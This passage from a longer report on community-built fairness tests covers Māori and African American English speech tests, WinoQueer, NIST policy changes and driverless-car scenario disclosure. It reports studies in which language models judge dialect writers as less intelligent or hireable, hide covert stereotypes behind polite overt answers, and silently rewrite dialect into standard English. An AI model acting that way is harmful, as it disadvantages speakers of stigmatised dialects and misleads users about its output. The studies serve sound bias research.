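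Te Hiku has also built its own test set for Māori speech, partly because it found the popular multilingual tests unsuitable. It criticises them for linguistic errors, poor pronunciation and a limited vocabulary, and its main example is FLEURS, a widely used collection of recordings in about a hundred languages. If a test contains mispronounced Māori, software that works well for fluent speakers can score worse than software that works better on the mispronounced speech. FLEURS appears in seven of the ten developers' reports that Metzger and colleagues examined.

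The drawback of this control is that developers who can't get the recordings can't test their products on them, and Māori speakers who use those products may never learn how badly they work. Te Hiku could reduce this problem without giving up control of the recordings by running companies' products on them itself and publishing only the scores. It would first need a guarantee that the companies wouldn't keep the audio. This arrangement would also stop developers from training on the test recordings.

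### Judgements about people who write in dialect

A language model can understand every word of a dialect and still treat its speakers worse, because it may draw conclusions about them from how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the speaker, without stating the speaker's race. In imaginary murder trials where the only evidence was a sentence the defendant had said, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the sentence was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

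*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), a later study of the same problem, explains that the models described African Americans in comparatively positive terms when a question mentioned race openly, but still attached negative stereotypes to the dialect. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models to avoid statements that people readily recognise as racist.

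Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of short texts with the same content in both varieties and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

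| Question about the text or its writer | Average change, in percentage points | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The first row shows the largest effect but not the most worrying one. Many people would say that a professional tone means standard English, so the models may partly be reflecting a convention, although Törnberg objects that it has no linguistic basis. Rating a person as less intelligent or less worth hiring when the content of the text hasn't changed is much harder to excuse.

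Törnberg also tested the models with first names, and the hiring result reversed. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more worth hiring than people with typically White names, by about 3 points on average. A company that checked its hiring software by swapping names, as many auditors do, would find no disadvantage for Black applicants. The same software could still mark down an applicant for writing "she happy", so dialect needs its own test cases.

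The experiment's main weakness is its texts. Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of documented features, and only 15 of the 35 pairs were introductions of the kind used for the hiring question. Real writers use only some of these features, and they often switch to standard English in job applications. The consistent results across 19 models are good evidence that the bias exists, but its size in an actual hiring system could be quite different.

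Test makers can't fix this by asking a language model for more natural examples. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the dialect that three models produce with native speakers' usage and found that they didn't match. A model may also rewrite dialect it is given into standard English without telling the user, a problem that *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits models for. So native speakers have to write or at least check the test sentences, which is a strong practical reason to involve them from the start.

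The problem also occurs outside the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models linked statements in African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives about housing than the same statements in standard American English. The stereotypes differed between the two dialects. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige in Nigeria, sometimes did better than American English. A test labelled "Nigerian users" that used only the standard variety could therefore miss Pidgin speakers, who are most at risk of harm.

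### Tests that start from a survey

Researchers usually choose which stereotypes to test, and they may not know which ones do the most harm. Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this in *WinoQueer*, a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people. They surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes and prejudice they had faced, then turned the answers into more than 45,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ group and the other applies the same words to straight or cisgender people. For example, one sentence might say that bisexual people can't make up their minds, and the other that straight people can't.

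A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the researchers could check which sentence in each pair got the higher one. An unbiased model would give the stereotype the higher probability about half the time. Most of the models they tested did so clearly more often. Further training on text about LGBTQ+ people reduced the bias somewhat, and social media posts by community members reduced it more than news articles about them.

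Because the test cases come from the survey, there is better reason to think they matter than if researchers had drawn them up alone. But they cover only what the respondents had experienced, and an online survey in English can't represent the experiences of LGBTQ+ people elsewhere. WinoQueer also requires the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences, which companies often don't let outsiders see. A community group can therefore run the test on an open model at home but may need a company's cooperation to run it on a commercial chatbot.

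The Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, offers a way round that obstacle. Its website Weval lets people publish a set of questions with a description of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain, then compares different models' answers. For instance, a disability group could ask how to report a broken lift at a station and specify that a good answer mustn't tell a wheelchair user to take the stairs. A group can do this without engineers, and it works on any chatbot that accepts text.

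Grading thousands of written answers by hand is slow, so such tests generally use another language model as the judge, and it may share the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research in which reward models, the software that scores a chatbot's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American language and often scored standard English higher. A group that tests answers in its dialect should have members grade a sample by hand. If they disagree with the automatic judge more often about answers in dialect than about answers in standard English, the automatic scores don't compare the two fairly.

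### What developers run on their own models

The reports that developers publish with their models show whether they use the tests that communities have published. Metzger and colleagues listed the test sets in ten such reports on speech recognition, which cover the 16 systems in their study. Developers used a test set 61 times, and in 12 of those cases the set had a particular focus on accents. OpenAI's use of CORAAL and NVIDIA's use of Casual Conversations, a collection designed for testing fairness, arguably belong in the count too, which would bring it to 14 of 61, or 23%. All ten reports included mainstream American English.

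OpenAI's 2022 report on Whisper is the only one of the ten that used CORAAL. OpenAI prepared the recordings with a script from FairSpeech, the project behind the five-company comparison. This is some of the best evidence that an outside audit changed what a developer tests. But OpenAI didn't include the matching interviews with white speakers, so its CORAAL score doesn't measure the racial gap.

None of the ten reports lists recordings from Howard or the Speech Accessibility Project. Most of the reports are older than the collections, so their absence is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems. The list for Google's 2025 system, for instance, comes from a 2023 Google paper. Companies may also run tests without publishing the scores, as Microsoft's announcement suggests. Private testing can improve a product, but without published scores the speakers cannot check the improvement or compare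 companies.

Developers of language models test for bias against particular groups. In 2025, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 and Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models both included scores on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Researchers at New York University wrote it to cover nine characteristics, including race, disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. A question might describe a young man and an old man in a shop and ask which was forgetful. Unless the text gives the answer, a fair model should reply that it can't tell.

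BBQ covers more groups than most tests, but it identifies people by an explicit description or a name. Newer models have learned to handle such cues carefully, and in Törnberg's experiment they overcorrected, which reversed the bias in hiring. A model could get an excellent BBQ score and still judge people by their dialect. Neither of the two reports compared dialects or gave a WinoQueer score.

Publishing a community-built test and its first results moves a failure to level 2 (measured once) on the scale of uptake. It reaches level 3 only when somebody reports the result for each new version, which a community can do itself if it has access to the products and enough money to keep testing. Because Howard decides who may use its recordings, it could also require every company that trains on them to publish its error rate on speakers whose recordings Howard has held back, and to update that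 figure with every major release.

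## Checking that the change is real and lasts

A company that trained its software on Howard's recordings could report a falling error rate on those recordings while its app still misunderstood other speakers of the same dialect. The same can happen with wheelchairs on a test track. People who get a new case added to a test still have to check whether products improved, and keep checking, because the next version of the test may drop the case.

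### The protocol and the published results

The easiest check is to compare the new protocol with the old one and see how much of the group's specification the new one includes. Announcements are a poor substitute. The White Line listed wheelchair users among the people its bill would protect, but the text a committee approved the next day did not include them.

The next step is to check whether the test's owner publishes a separate result for the group, and how old that result is. In June 2026, NIST's summary table of demographic gaps in one-to-one face matching still had an update date of 5 March 2025. A developer could have released several new versions of its software in those 15 months.

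### Published cases and new ones

Retesting on fresh cases costs more than reusing the old ones, but it is the only way to find out whether a developer has tuned its software to the test. Suppose a rating programme publishes 1,000 recordings of wheelchair users crossing roads, and a developer then updates its software. An outside laboratory films 1,000 new crossings and runs the old and new versions on them to check whether the new one does better.

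| Wheelchair users missed | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 20% |
| New version | 4% | 15% |

The new version missed 4% of the published cases, which the developer could study, and 15% of the new crossings. The old version missed 20% of both sets, so the new crossings are about as hard as the published ones. The 15% is therefore the better estimate of how likely the software is to miss the next wheelchair user. The real improvement is about 5 points, or a quarter of the misses, rather than the 16 points measured on the published cases.

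Groups can easily forget to test the old version on the new cases. If the old version missed 30% of them and the new version missed 15%, the new crossings would be harder than the earlier ones, and the developer would have halved the misses. But developers often withdraw old versions before anyone thinks of retesting them. A group can prepare by recording a reserve set of cases at the start, running the current product on it, and keeping the recordings and results private until the next version appears.

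Sample size matters here too. With 1,000 new crossings, the true improvement behind the measured 5 points could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 points, and 60 crossings would be too few to tell it from no improvement.

Engineers can tune a system to the test cases without cheating, because they naturally work on failures they can replay. A fix for one wheelchair at one junction may not help with a different wheelchair or junction. The 2019 retest of face-analysis products reused the original portraits, so it couldn't show whether the products had improved in general or only on those faces.

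Developers find it harder to tune a system to test cases they can't see. In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit their software and NIST runs it. None of the photographs in the 2019 study came from the internet (infoDOCKET, 2019), so developers couldn't have downloaded them for training.

Even when a test suite is hidden, each score its owner reports reveals some information about the suite. Suppose a developer submits 50 versions of a system that each have a true miss rate of 15% for a group, and the suite has 200 cases for that group. If luck affects each version's score independently, the best of the 50 will appear to miss only about 9%. The owner can reduce this problem by limiting how often developers may submit.

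Rotating the cases also helps. A programme could replace a third of them each year and publish the retired ones, so that engineers still have failures to learn from. It should report results on the new third separately. In the example, a suite with two-thirds published cases (4% missed) and one-third new ones (15% missed) would have a combined miss rate of about 8%. That would look like a large improvement, even though the system still missed 15% of the new cases.

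### Products on sale and later versions

The newest product may be better than the ones people encounter. To estimate how much a new test improved a car model, testers can compare the model before and after the test was introduced, then make the same comparison in a market where the test doesn't apply. Suppose the miss rate for wheelchair users falls from 20% to 8% in Europe, where a rating programme has added the case, and from 20% to 16% in the United States, where no programme has. General progress would explain about 4 points of the European improvement, and the rating could explain the other 8. The rating's true effect could be larger if the carmaker also uses some of the European software in its American cars, because part of the American improvement could then come from the rating too.

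Old cars stay on the road as well. If owners replace 6% of them each year, only 30% of the European cars will have the better system after five years. The average miss rate will then be 16.4%, so a wheelchair user crossing the street will get less than a third of the benefit.

After that, the group should save dated copies of the protocol and the results, and compare them with each new edition. A test's owner can delete a case openly, but can also merge it into a broader class, make it optional or stop reporting its score. These changes are sometimes justified. If every product has passed a case for years, the track time may be better used on a harder one. An occasional surprise run of the old case would still catch software that has got worse.

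### What the US government removed in 2025

Political decisions can reverse progress much faster. NIST develops methods for measuring AI with help from a consortium that originally had more than 280 member organisations. In early March 2025, it sent members a revised research agreement. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, explains that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The previous agreement had encouraged them to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. Biometric Update reports that NIST went further and told members to remove the three terms from their objectives. NIST's later lists of skills fit Smith's narrower account.

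In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk management framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. An executive order issued the same day, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covered the language models that federal agencies buy. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo from the White House budget office, required new contracts for these models to include terms on the order's "Unbiased AI Principles". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procedures, according to ExecutiveGov, and the Department of Energy issued its own instructions in May.

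The position in late 2026 is mixed:

| Part of the federal work | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Skills NIST seeks in research partners | No mention of fairness or responsible AI; testing methods, data documentation and explainability remain |
| The consortium's projects | Six task groups, none with a stated aim of comparing results between demographic groups |
| NIST's risk management framework | Still the 2023 version in August 2026, with a revision in progress |
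| Federal contracts for language models | Must include terms on the Unbiased AI Principles |
| NIST's tests of face software | Continue, with results by sex and region of birth |

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is the clearest case of an order that the agency hasn't finished carrying out. It still lists fairness, "with their harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Anyone who relies on that wording in a contract or complaint should save a copy now.

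In May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and announced the six task groups. One has "Bias Effects" in its title, but it covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and it aims to make language models useful for intelligence analysis. The skills list that NIST updated in October also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, so a search for the old terms would miss parts of it.

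A disability organisation could still apply to join, since NIST accepts any organisation with relevant expertise, products or data. But it would give up some freedom to campaign, because NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limit members to one approved statement about the consortium and tell them to send op-eds and similar pieces to NIST for clearance. The FAQs also say that much of the consortium's earlier work will continue.

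NIST continued its face testing throughout this period. It updated its guide to the demographic results for face searches in December 2025. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covered new results for software that estimates age from a face. The developer Cognitec had reduced its error for East African women. Onfido's product had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest yet, and 12.8% for men, the second lowest. Its rate was about twice as high for men even though it ranked among the best products tested for both sexes, and this gap is visible only because NIST reports results for men and women separately.

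Nobody in government has explained why this work survived. It serves agencies that buy face recognition, and its vocabulary is technical. NIST's guide uses "demographic differential" rather than "bias" because "bias" has too many meanings. NIST was already using the term in 2022, so it didn't adopt the term to get past the new administration.

Britain made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias (Fortune, 2025). The National Physical Laboratory, a separate body, continued to test how police face recognition performed for different ethnic groups.

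### Whether fairness testing is ideological

The US administration's reason was that developers had been building political aims into their products. In its July 2025 order, it objected to an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. According to the plan, as quoted in IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, federal purchases should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas".

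Smith replies that AI systems work measurably worse for some people and that calling research on this "ideological" is itself a political position. Smith and colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its responses to varieties other than standard American and British English were 9% worse on comprehension, 15% worse on condescension and 25% worse on demeaning content. Someone who has to use a chatbot to claim a public benefit can't easily avoid these problems.

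The two sides use different language, but both complain about inaccurate pictures. Smith also describes image generators that showed women in only 16% of pictures of financial analysts, though women hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States. That complaint is much like the one about Vikings. The two sides disagree about what a picture should match. A generator could copy today's workforce or show an even mix, and we can't determine which is right by measuring.

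Most failures that affected groups report, such as a transcript that gets the speaker's words wrong or a car that hits a wheelchair user, don't involve that kind of choice. The government's argument is a reasonable objection to some tests of images and opinions, but a weak reason to drop fairness from a list of testing skills. Agencies may still ask vendors for model evaluations under the budget office's memo, according to ExecutiveGov, so a group could urge an agency to request accuracy results for each dialect its callers speak.

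### What it costs the people represented

Testing depends on people who are often unpaid. Sixty wheelchair users who each spend four hours at a track give 240 hours, or six working weeks. Paying them $30 an hour would cost $7,200, a small sum compared with the cost of cars, engineers and a track. Accessible transport and personal assistants cost extra. Payment may reduce a disabled person's means-tested benefits, so organisers should ask participants how they want to be paid.

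Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that developers already depend on much unacknowledged work, such as labelling data. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation takes credit for consulting people without giving them real influence. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful about projects that communities run for their own benefit, such as Te Hiku Media's work on Māori speech, but they also warn that participation can become a way to extract knowledge and labour.

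Later research suggests the warning was justified. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, reviewed published projects and interviewed the people behind some of them. Most projects consulted participants on limited questions while the developers kept the important decisions. Before agreeing to take part, a group can therefore ask whether it may change the pass mark, stop publication or end the project. If the answer to all three is no, its members are only supplying data, and the organisers should pay and credit them for it.

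Participants also have to reveal personal information, because a fair test needs to record who is disabled and often their race, age and sex. If only two of the sixty volunteers are Black women who use powered wheelchairs, a table that gives their results separately could identify them to anyone who knew they had taken part. Organisers can hide results for groups of fewer than, say, ten people, but that again obscures the results of the women most likely to be overlooked in an average. Organisers would do better to recruit more of these women, or to ask the two whether they accept the risk.

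Control over recordings is hard to recover after a developer has trained software on them, because a project can order the files deleted but that may not remove their effect on the software. The same recordings of stammering that could help a company build a better transcriber could also help an employer build software that detects stammering in job interviews. Volunteers can ask for a licence that permits only testing, and can give the recordings to an independent laboratory instead of the developer.

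### Reasons to refuse

Some people don't want a system to get better at recognising them. Nabil Hassein, a Black technologist, argued in the 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* that the police would use better software to watch and arrest Black people, so Black people had no reason to want it improved. On this view, an audit that leads a company to fix a system's errors makes a harmful product more effective and easier to sell.

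Improvement can also lead to wider use. Suppose a police force scans 100,000 people a year and wrongly flags one in 1,000, or 100 people. A new version wrongly flags one in 10,000. If the force then decides that the software is fair enough to scan a million people a year, it will still wrongly flag 100 people, while scanning ten times as many people as before.

The usual reply is that organisations use these systems whether or not anyone has tested them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. That is a minimum, since people don't always learn that a face recognition search led the police to them. One of those arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours over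 a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

Her case gives each side some support. More accurate software might not have matched her. But the police also had footage that should have ruled her out, and better matching would not make officers look at it. In Britain, police chiefs who knew about a racial gap in their search software went back to the setting that produced the gap.

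Measuring a failure doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. The US government's case against Rite Aid was based on false matches, and it ended in a five-year ban rather than a better product. A group that opposes face surveillance can demand error rates from the police and use them to argue for a ban, while refusing to supply photographs for training. If the next version makes fewer errors, the group's case will be weaker, so it should also make arguments that don't depend on errors, such as the right to walk down a street unwatched.

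Refusal makes most sense when recognition itself causes the harm and people have a realistic chance of stopping the system. Neither is true for a wheelchair user in front of a moving car. They are safer if the car recognises them, and its maker hasn't asked their permission. Speech software falls in between. A speaker may want accurate captions but object to a call centre that identifies dialects, and the same recordings could improve both systems.

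### What driverless-car companies would have to disclose

A group that presses for inclusion may not be able to see the tests. Driverless-car companies, for example, run many of their tests in simulation, using private collections of scenarios. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), engineers at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, explain that they find dangerous situations through data on human driving, the company's own tests and expert knowledge. This account lets outsiders judge the method, but to judge how well the tests cover wheelchair users, they also need to know how many scenarios include one, how the wheelchair users move and how often the software fails in those scenarios.

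Even a count of test scenarios can mislead. A company might announce 2,000 wheelchair scenarios that are really 20 recordings, each replayed at 100 combinations of speed and distance. If the outcomes within each recording are moderately alike, the 2,000 scenarios give about as much information as 40 independent cases. The 20 recordings also might not include anyone travelling backwards or crossing at night.

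Companies have sensible reasons for keeping scenarios private. Scenarios are expensive to collect, and publishing them all would make it easier for developers to tune systems to pass those particular cases. But a company can describe what a test suite contains without releasing it. NIST, for example, keeps the photographs it uses for face searches private, but reports that the database has 727,975 pictures of 349,746 people, lists the countries of birth it used and gives the number of people in each group.

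A driverless-car company could publish a similar table for every group that worries about coverage:

| Disclosure | Invented entry for wheelchair users |
|---|---|
| Cases and people | 2,000 scenarios based on 140 people |
| Variety | 45% at night; 60% powered chairs; 6% travelling backwards |
| Result for this version | 14 collisions, 9 of them at night |
| Result for the last version | 31 collisions on the same scenarios |
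| Effect of a failure | An engineer must explain each collision before release |
| Changes to the suite | 120 scenarios added, 8 removed, with reasons |

An independent inspector would then have to check the table. The inspector could draw 60 of the 2,000 scenarios at random, confirm that each contains what the company claims, and watch the current software run on it. If all 60 descriptions are right, probably no more than 5% of the rest are wrong. The inspector should also bring some new scenarios, because the company has had time to tune its software to the existing ones.

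The company could publish a digital fingerprint of its list of test scenarios to deter quiet deletions. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. An inspector who later sees the list can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has removed an awkward case since the fingerprint was published. Cities and transport authorities that license driverless taxis could make all this a condition of the permit, and require the inspector to keep the scenarios confidential.
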